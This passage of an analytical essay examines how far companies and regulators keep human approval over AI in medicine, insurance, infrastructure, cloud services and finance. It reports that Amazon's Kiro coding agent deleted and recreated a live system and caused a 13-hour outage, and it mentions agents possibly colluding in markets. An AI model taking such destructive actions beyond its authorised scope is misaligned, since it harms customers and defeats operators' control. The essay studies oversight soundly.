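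The trial's main result, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was the rate of cancers found between screening rounds, some of which an earlier reading had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group.

The Swedish result is more encouraging about human reviewers than the Nottingham mammography experiment, perhaps because the Nottingham team chose many cases its AI tool got wrong, while the Swedish radiologists saw an ordinary mix. A radiologist using AI can do worse on the rare cases the AI gets wrong and still do better overall.

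At least one hospital, Capio Sankt Göran in Stockholm, has acted on evidence like this by having an AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan. In its earlier study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and an AI together found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

In both Swedish examples, human control over the same decision loosened over time, which counts against the claim. But it loosened from two people to one, after a large study, and a radiologist still reads every mammogram. MASAI assigned the second reader much as mortgage lenders assigned underwriters, to the cases the software rated riskiest. A missed cancer is as serious in a woman with a score of 3 as in one with a score of 10, so the extra human attention depended on the chance of disease rather than on the stakes.

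### Prescriptions without a prescriber

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4. It covers about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and treatments for heart failure, but no controlled substances. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah waived its rules for a 12-month trial.

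The AI gets its independence in stages. In the version that Doctronic proposed and the state accepted, which is attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), they are:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
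| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This schedule drops prior approval while the stakes stay the same, since a drug is as dangerous for the 1,251st patient as for the first. At every stage, the AI must still pass difficult cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

A record of 250 cases is too short to detect rare errors reliably. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals contained none, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 contained none. In a second pilot, the company Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests in that pilot and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows up to four disagreements in the first stage and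 nine in the second, and agreement is only useful if the physicians are right.

In practice, the state has applied the first stage more strictly than the agreement's wording suggests. Deseret News (2026) reported that the AI must complete 250 refills in each of nine classes of drugs, which makes 2,250 altogether. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to the Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

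The pilot was also much smaller than its publicity suggested. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state records published by the broadcaster KUER and reported in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). With fewer than 600 refills, no more than two of the nine classes could have reached 250. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's earlier slides for its medical board, described the system as generally overcautious, which may partly explain why it completed so few.

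Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. However, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that they flagged for safety. If these were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of the total. A physician could stop such a renewal in the first stage, but nobody would review most of them in the third.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the first stage, but it can't justify the third, which was the board's concern.

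The state argues more convincingly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often get limited individual review. If a busy doctor renews a blood-pressure drug without reviewing the case, an AI that asks about side effects and other medicines could well be an improvement. But researchers note in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that no public information shows that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list require blood tests for safe use. The AI can ask whether the patient has had the test, but the patient may not know that the result was bad.

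Liability for errors is also less clear than with IDx-DR. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the same researchers report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require arbitration and disclaim a doctor–patient relationship. The state has since listed changes to clarify liability among its improvements to the pilot. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled these questions because hardly anyone has brought them such cases.

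Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that one approved use of AI quickly leads to others. By October, Utah had let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions as well as renewals, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Fewer advance checks may be reasonable for acne cream, and would fit the claim that people keep tighter control when more is at stake. The state has also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

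Federal law could still stop some of this. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

### Refusals signed in a second

Health insurers use software to decide what they won't pay for. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

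Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that the insurer accepted as reasons for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system put the claim into a batch for a company doctor to refuse. The doctor could sign the whole batch without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or refuse far fewer claims.

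Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. The stakes were therefore lower than when an insurer refuses an operation, but a patient could still get an unexpected bill for several hundred dollars and may decide against the test next time.

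On paper, a person at Cigna approved each decision before it took effect, so a survey of how insurers supervise their software would have counted all 300,000 decisions as made by people. State laws that reserve refusals for clinicians would make little difference to a process like this unless they also required the clinician to look at the case.

### A forecast that may have become a limit

The dispute over nH Predict concerns patients who were still receiving care. The software came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need a nursing home or similar care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

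STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. Staff held to that margin have almost no control over the decision, however well they know the patient.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict software in place of doctors' judgement and that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians make coverage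 decisions, so the case depends partly on whether people actually made them.

The 90% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show that nine refusals in ten were wrong. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and they probably have some of the strongest cases. KFF, a health research organisation, has better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. Out of 1,000 refusals, that comes to 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 883, so we can't tell how many of them were wrong.

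A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose while the company was automating more of its reviews. That fits the families' account, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional refusals were mistakes.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can provide these treatments without requesting approval first, but the companies then review the claim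 before Medicare pays it.

Medicare has good reason to look at these treatments, since its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and better medicine is unlikely to explain all of the increase. The agency that runs Medicare says a licensed clinician, not a machine, must make every refusal. It left out emergency care and other services where a delay could be dangerous.

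Critics object that each company receives a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatment. A company therefore gains from a refusal and loses some of that gain when its own clinician overturns one. Medicare replies that it adjusts the payments for review quality and can audit the reviews. How well this works will depend on whether the auditors look for wrong refusals among patients who never appealed.

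### When catching an error costs money

The cost model assumes that an error costs the buyer something, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually saves money, at least at first. Suppose an insurer is about to wrongly refuse a $350 blood test. If its doctor catches the error, the insurer pays $350. If the doctor signs without looking and 5% of patients appeal successfully, the insurer pays $17.50 on average. Catching the error therefore costs the insurer $332.50 more, plus the doctor's time. The insurer needs a doctor's signature if the law or its contracts require one, but it gains nothing if the doctor reviews claims more carefully.

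Lawsuits, fines, lost customers and professional ethics can change this calculation. Insurers also have a legitimate reason to refuse useless treatment, because everyone who pays premiums pays for it. But insurers' incentives are very different from those of IDx-DR's maker, which has to pay if its system misses a disease.

| | IDx-DR | Cigna's PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | None in an all-clear | A doctor signed each refusal | Disputed |
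| Who loses from an error | The patient, and the maker through its liability | Mainly the patient | Mainly the patient |
| How outsiders learned about performance | A trial with targets set in advance | Journalists | Journalists and a lawsuit |

Of the three systems, the one that decides without a clinician has the best evidence that it works. This is some evidence against the popular version of the optimists' claim, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's version.

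Three products are too few to show that liability made the difference. The FDA required evidence from IDx-DR before anyone could sell it, while an insurer can introduce claims software without a comparable trial. The insurers' cases also became known because something seemed to have gone wrong, and doctors at other insurers may read their files carefully. In a fairer comparison, independent doctors would use records that insurers already hold to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and count the errors, as the eye trial did.

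## Power, water, telecoms and data centres

One wrong command to a power grid or water plant can affect a whole city within minutes, whereas a health insurer's software harms patients one refusal at a time. The equipment that carries out such commands, which engineers call operational technology, opens valves, switches circuits and keeps networks running, so a mistake can injure people or wreck machines that take months to replace.

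The power companies that have described their use of AI mostly restrict it to advice and paperwork. This fits the idea that buyers are more careful when more is at stake, but regulation probably explains part of it. Google, which had more freedom to choose, gave AI direct control of the cooling in several data centres about two years after it began using AI for advice.

### Advice, commands and older automation

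Suppose a water company uses AI to forecast tomorrow's demand. The forecast is only a recommendation, and an engineer can ignore it if it looks absurd. If the AI sets the chlorine dose itself, a mistake may send unsafe water to people's taps before anyone notices. The dosing system counts as monitoring if someone is watching it and as full autonomy if no one is.

Infrastructure companies let machines act alone long before modern AI, sometimes where the stakes were highest. When a protective relay detects a short circuit on a power line, it opens a breaker in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval. If a fault would destroy a $5 million transformer unless the breaker opened within a fifth of a second, an operator who took 20 seconds to approve the command would lose the transformer every time. In the cost model, delay had a fixed cost, but here the cost grows with the stakes, so requiring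 approval never becomes worthwhile.

High stakes alone therefore don't lead these buyers to require human approval. They let the relay act without it because the relay follows a simple rule that engineers can test in advance. Modern AI is much harder to test, so the optimists' claim depends on whether buyers will be slower to let AI act without approval.

### Guidance and binding rules

The fullest official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. When AI only makes recommendations, operators can put these through the procedure they already use to approve changes. When AI changes the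 instructions that run the equipment, the agencies want points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. This is weaker than requiring prior approval of every command, because the AI could still act alone between those points.

The agencies also want operators to be able to bypass the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they do so. Manual control works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode that skill. They are firmest about safety, writing that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

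Another recommendation is to send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to the network. An AI that can't access the network can't open a valve, and hackers can't use it to get into the plant. WaterISAC, the water industry's security centre, passed the guidance on in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) and warned that attackers increasingly target this kind of equipment.

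The guidance is voluntary, and the binding rules have much less to do with AI. In North America, power companies must follow security standards that an industry body, NERC, writes and the US energy regulator approves. The regulator approved 11 updated standards in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), but the update was about virtual machines rather than AI.

These standards could still affect AI agents, according to an opinion post on Energy Central. They require people to have a background check and training before getting full electronic access to the systems that run the grid. The standards neither allow nor forbid AI, but some people in the industry want to rewrite them so that an agent could qualify for access as an employee does. The post opposes this because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a fixed problem won't return. The rewrite would let power companies give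 agents much more control without breaking any rule.

US rules have long allowed only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no separate rule on how much control AI may have. One of its data scientists said in early 2025 that existing regulations were flexible enough to cover many uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). In slides, the NRC describes a scale from automation without AI to complete AI autonomy, and suggests that the amount of regulatory review could depend partly on where a system falls on it. The NRC's web page on AI, updated in November 2026, mentions a September workshop on the subject but no new requirements.

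Much existing nuclear guidance assumes that people run the plant. Nuclear Engineering International cites advice on keeping control rooms habitable after an accident, with clean air and low radiation. If AI ran the plant, the advice might only need to cover protecting the equipment.

| Rule or guidance | What it means for AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Limit active control without a person in the loop, and keep a fallback | No |
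| North American grid security standards | Restrict access to grid systems, with no rule for or against AI | Yes |
| US nuclear regulations | Existing safety rules apply, with no separate rule on AI control | Yes |
| UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators' principles | General advice on using AI safely | No |
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers for AI safety components in critical infrastructure | From December 2027 |

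The three nuclear regulators published their principles in 2024. Himmelstein (2024), in *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector*, summarises them and argues that nuclear plants must adopt AI to compete with other sources of electricity.

### Grids, reactors and phone networks

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes AI as a source of forecasts and advice, which is the lowest rung of the ladder. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that AI can give control-room staff real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments. But an operator with one minute to prevent a blackout may have little choice but to follow the advice. The power engineers' association CIGRE warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI's decisions affect the grid. In the cost model, that would make reviewers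 worse at catching errors.

Nuclear plants mostly use AI as a research assistant. In late 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The tool was "for now" only meant to help workers find their way through technical documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025). The tool's supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched a similar assistant called NIVA for the whole US industry in August 2026. NIVA answers questions using regulations, technical reports and records of past problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

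Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered this kind of AI in 2026 and most accepted. So far, the language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". An industry can therefore adopt AI quickly while keeping it away from the most dangerous equipment, as the optimists expect.

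The assistants can still cause harm. If NIVA fails to find an old report about a faulty valve, the engineer who asked may miss it too, as the Nottingham radiologists missed cancers that their AI tool left unmarked.

Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that their tool could eventually play a more direct role in operations. But Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, has since said that AI won't make decisions about running plants in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report. Lauderdale cited regulation and risk, so the caution isn't purely the buyers' choice.

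Automatic control of a reactor is at least technically possible. In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the US (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). But a university can use a small research reactor for tests that no power company would try on a commercial one.

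Telecoms companies are more open about wanting networks that run themselves. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, full autonomy. Operators such as China Mobile have made level 4 a goal. At that level, software handles most situations without human approval, which would count as monitoring or full autonomy. But a company could presumably reach level 4 and still have engineers approve any change that could cut off a whole city.

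The public evidence about all these industries is thin and consists largely of white papers, announcements and interviews with suppliers. ERCOT's paper describes what AI can do rather than how often its operators rely on it. Companies rarely publish how often staff reject their software's advice or which commands it may send without approval. They have a good reason to keep the list of commands secret, since it would help attackers, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether a utility has loosened control over the same equipment in recent years.

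Some control may also have passed to AI largely unnoticed. CISA and its partners report that suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, and that some local controllers already run small models for tasks such as balancing loads. They advise buyers to demand details of these features and a way to switch them off.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are the best-documented case of a company that moved from taking an AI's advice to letting it issue commands. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove heat from the servers, which shut down or suffer damage if the cooling fails. Google bears much of that loss itself, so it has good reason to be careful.

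In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff applied by hand. Its neural networks also predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that no change would push the data centre past its operating limits. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

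Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. It works in a five-minute cycle:

1. The AI receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. It picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits.
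4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions and carries them out.

The data-centre staff had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations took them too much effort. With a cycle every five minutes, they would have had to approve 288 sets of recommendations a day. Suppose the AI saves a data centre $100,000 a month, or about $12 per cycle. If review and delay cost $10 each time, as in the wire-transfer example, approval would have used up nearly all the savings.

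Google put eight safeguards in place before it let the AI control cooling without human approval. Among them, the AI discards actions when it isn't confident about their effects. Operators define the safety limits, and the local control system checks each action against its own limits. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for safety. Staff can take over at any time, and the cooling then returns to ordinary rules.

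The two years of experience were incomplete evidence of what would happen if the AI acted alone. Staff carried out its recommendations and could ignore any that looked dangerous, so a good safety record from that period partly reflects their judgement. The later nine months of direct control are more relevant, and energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% during them. Direct control didn't necessarily save less than advice had in 2016, because Google may have measured the two figures against different baselines.

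This case counts against the claim because human control loosened over time. The AI at first recommended settings, then chose them while people only monitored it. But Google lowered the stakes first, much as programmers do with a sandbox. With two sets of limits around the AI, a bad decision was more likely to waste electricity than to overheat the servers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the case as an example of the control they recommend. However, it is a poor guide to what an ordinary utility would do, because Google helped build the AI and could test it on its own equipment.

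### The outage at Amazon

Cloud companies also use AI agents to maintain the software their customers depend on. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

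Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, in the form of a role with the wrong access settings, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one region. Amazon says no customer asked about it.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and also have access it should never have had. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI-caused outage on humans* reasonably notes that an AI made this mistake, even though a person could have made the same one.

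Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's article. The agents reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and no second person had to review their changes.

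Amazon tightened its rules afterwards by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This supports the optimists, because the company added human control after a fairly small accident. However, The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* notes that Amazon didn't make clear whether the requirement covers access by agents. Amazon's managers were also encouraging more use of AI, and had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week, according to the newspaper's report.

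Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, and outsiders have no incident records to check which account is right.

A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Ordinary automation can therefore do more damage than an agent. But their failure rates are hard to compare, because the public usually hears about an agent's part in an outage only if an employee tells a journalist.

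## Whether competition, cost and accidents change how much approval buyers keep

Amazon began requiring peer review after an outage, while Google stopped having staff approve cooling settings because it took them too much effort. So buyers sometimes add human control and sometimes remove it. Removal seems more common, but there is little evidence that competition causes it. In most documented cases, growing trust in AI and the effort of reviewing explain it at least as well.

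### How to recognise erosion caused by competition

A buyer might stop requiring human approval because rivals have become faster, the AI has become more accurate, or the law no longer requires it. Faster rivals are a more worrying reason than better AI, because a buyer trying to keep up may drop approval while the AI still makes as many errors as before, as in the two-firm game.

To attribute a loss of human approval to competition, we would need to see buyers stop requiring it after their rivals sped up, while the use, the stakes, the AI's error rate and the law stayed the same. Suppose two freight brokers use the same agent. One has several rivals, and the other is the only broker on an island. If both stop requiring human approval for bookings after an update halves the agent's errors, the likely reason is better AI. If only the broker with rivals stops, just after one of them starts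 confirming bookings instantly, the likely reason is competition.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI agents. The reasons firms give are weaker evidence, partly because a firm would rather say it trusts its AI than say it fears its rivals.

### Firms that removed people and firms that brought them back

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, employees had checked whether changes to products such as Instagram could violate users' privacy or harm children. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from AI. Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would still have people handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating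 reviews in sensitive areas, such as risks to young people.

Competition could explain this kind of change, but a company without rivals would also like to release products sooner. Most of the harm from a bad product change falls on users, which gives Meta less reason to pay for review. An internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep responsibility for products and data in the EU, where the rules for online platforms are stricter. If people there kept reviewing more changes than in America, the likely reason would be the law, since Meta has much the same rivals in both places.

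In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 call-centre job cuts after admitting that it had been wrong to think a voice bot made those staff unnecessary.

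Neither company made a person approve the AI's answers in advance, but both added people despite being in competitive markets, which we wouldn't expect if competition simply drove standards down. Customer service is a favourable case for the argument from self-interest, because an annoyed customer complains within minutes and may leave, whereas Meta may never find out that a change to Instagram harmed a teenager.

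### When review costs more than the AI

The formula for when approval is worth its cost doesn't include the price of AI, so cheaper AI alone gives a rational buyer no reason to drop approval. But it does make review a larger share of the total cost. If an agent processes an invoice for $1 and a person checks it for $5, review is 83% of the total. If the agent's price falls to 10 cents, review is 98%, and a manager who needs to save money can save little without cutting review.

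Cheaper AI also leads companies to use more of it. An employee who spends a minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes ten actions a minute completes 4,800 in the same period, so checking them all requires ten full-time reviewers.

Financial supervisors have begun to doubt that human approval can keep up with AI agents. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that in October 2024 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said the Bank should think about where it might be content with automated decisions and where "there should be a human in the loop". By June 2026 Breeden considered it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. Seers (2026) reports that Breeden also signalled that AI might need its own financial rules, though the Bank had for years considered the existing ones sufficient.

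The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said their usual way of validating models, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, wouldn't be sustainable as agents spread. Participants also said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. These firms would save money if supervisors agreed, but most supported the existing rules and saw no need yet for detailed new ones on AI.

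The argument about scale holds for most actions but not for the largest ones. Suppose an agent makes 50,000 payments a day, and 20 of them exceed $1 million. One employee could review those 20 within a working day, spending 20 minutes on each. Approval becomes impractical at high stakes only if the dangerous actions are very numerous or very fast, or if the danger comes from many small actions together.

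Some banks may also be assigning scarce reviewers to the wrong systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members said that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk under the Bank's model risk principles, which makes it harder to match controls to the actual risk. If a bank relaxed its controls on a tool that summarises meetings, it would have less control overall but would be no less careful about payments.

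### What IOSCO expects

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. It gives regulators questions to ask firms, but Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that it isn't binding. ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* describes the toolkit's four levels of human oversight, which match the ladder of control except at the bottom, where AI plays no active role.

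Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, told the IA (2026), the trade body for UK investment managers, that supervisors "will always expect to have a human somewhere in the chain". Nathanail also expects firms to be able to shut an AI down, and to base the level of oversight partly on the AI's possible effect on the market. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) therefore overstates IOSCO's position when it interprets the toolkit and similar documents as regulators conceding that human oversight can't keep up with agents.

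"Somewhere in the chain", however, is a loose requirement. A firm could meet it by having a trader approve every order, or perhaps by having a manager set limits once a year. IOSCO therefore supports the claim that riskier uses need more human control, but doesn't commit regulators to any particular amount.

### AI that checks other AI

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes a compromise in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Customers sort an agent's actions into three tiers by how much harm they could do and whether they can be reversed. The agent takes first-tier actions alone, notifies someone about second-tier actions, and waits for approval of third-tier actions. An automated check removes actions that break the rules before a person sees them.

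The automated check can itself be an AI model, an approach sometimes called "AI as a judge". Shaping Tomorrow reports that some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. The invented figures below show how this could work better than requiring approval for every payment. In this example, an agent prepares 10,000 payments, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer is assumed to be more alert when errors are common.

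| Process | Payments a person reviews | Wrong ones among them | Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| A good AI judge selects 500 | 500 | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| An AI judge that shares the agent's blind spots selects 500 | 500 | 40 | 75% | 30 |

The judge removes 95% of human approvals whether it is good or poor. The company catches more errors than before if the judge is good, and fewer if it is poor. The company may not know which kind it has, because nobody looks at the 9,500 payments that the judge passes. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of those as well.

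Regulators are also badly placed to notice when a firm's AI judge fails, and will probably find out afterwards from records. Most members that answered a survey for IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) didn't use AI in their own monitoring, and only a few monitored markets in real time.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the blog for Bank of England staff, suggests that the financial system's shared infrastructure could serve as a checkpoint for monitoring and controlling agents. Competition could weaken such a checkpoint less than it weakens each firm's own review. If every payment has to pass the same check, no firm can get ahead of its rivals by dropping it.

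### Lawsuits and insurance

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told him, as it would be for information on any page of its website. Tech Jack Solutions argues that a company liable for what a chatbot says is certainly liable for what an agent does.

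That may well be right, but the award was only about C$800. In the wire-transfer example, approval is worth its cost only above $1,000. At those costs, an airline would lose less by paying such a claim than by having someone check every answer. Lawsuits will make buyers more careful only if awards are much larger or claims much more common.

It is also unclear who would pay for many of the errors agents make with money. In the June speech, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, Breeden listed liability for erroneous or fraudulent transactions among the biggest open issues for agents that shop and pay. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered compensation unresolved, according to Business Quarter. If customers end up bearing these losses, banks and shops will have less reason to require approval.

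Insurers have responded to AI in two ways, which should have different effects on how much approval buyers keep. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, offered wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. A buyer that loses cover must pay for the AI's errors itself, so it has more reason to keep approval. In contrast, the start-up Armilla began offering policies in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such cover weakens the buyer's reason to check the AI's work, but the assessment could still keep bad systems out of use.

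Insurers worry most about many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could cope with a loss of $400 million at one company, but not with one AI failure that caused 10,000 losses.

### Losses that no single buyer bears

The Bank of England gave a similar warning about the financial system in its *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November 2026. The Bank wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that shared technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together.

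A bank run shows how agents could cause harm without making a mistake. Suppose a sound bank holds £10 billion of deposits but only £2 billion in cash. Customers' agents manage £3 billion of those deposits and all watch the same news. When a worrying story appears, each agent moves its owner's money to a safer bank. People might take two weeks to move the same money, which would give the bank time to borrow or sell assets, but the agents take ten minutes and the bank runs out of cash.

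Asking each customer to judge the transfer wouldn't help much, since moving the money is sensible for anyone who expects others to do the same. Approval would help mainly by slowing the transfers down. In the cost model, delay only hurts the buyer, but here it benefits everyone else. A customer who switches to a faster agent has no reason to consider that benefit, so competition could remove it even if all the agents were perfectly reliable.

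The Bank is therefore considering controls on the whole market. According to Seers, these include circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a crash, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. But investors who expect a kill switch to halt trading may rush to sell before it does.

So far these are warnings about what could happen. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, thinks trading agents could also collude and threaten liquidity, or how easily investors can buy and sell. The Bank is testing whether agents would copy each other and deepen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one project, run with the Bank for International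 Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, "strongly" encouraged boards of financial firms to consider safeguards for AI, including agents, according to GMA Network's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. This is only mild encouragement, because a board can consider a safeguard and still decide that it costs too much.

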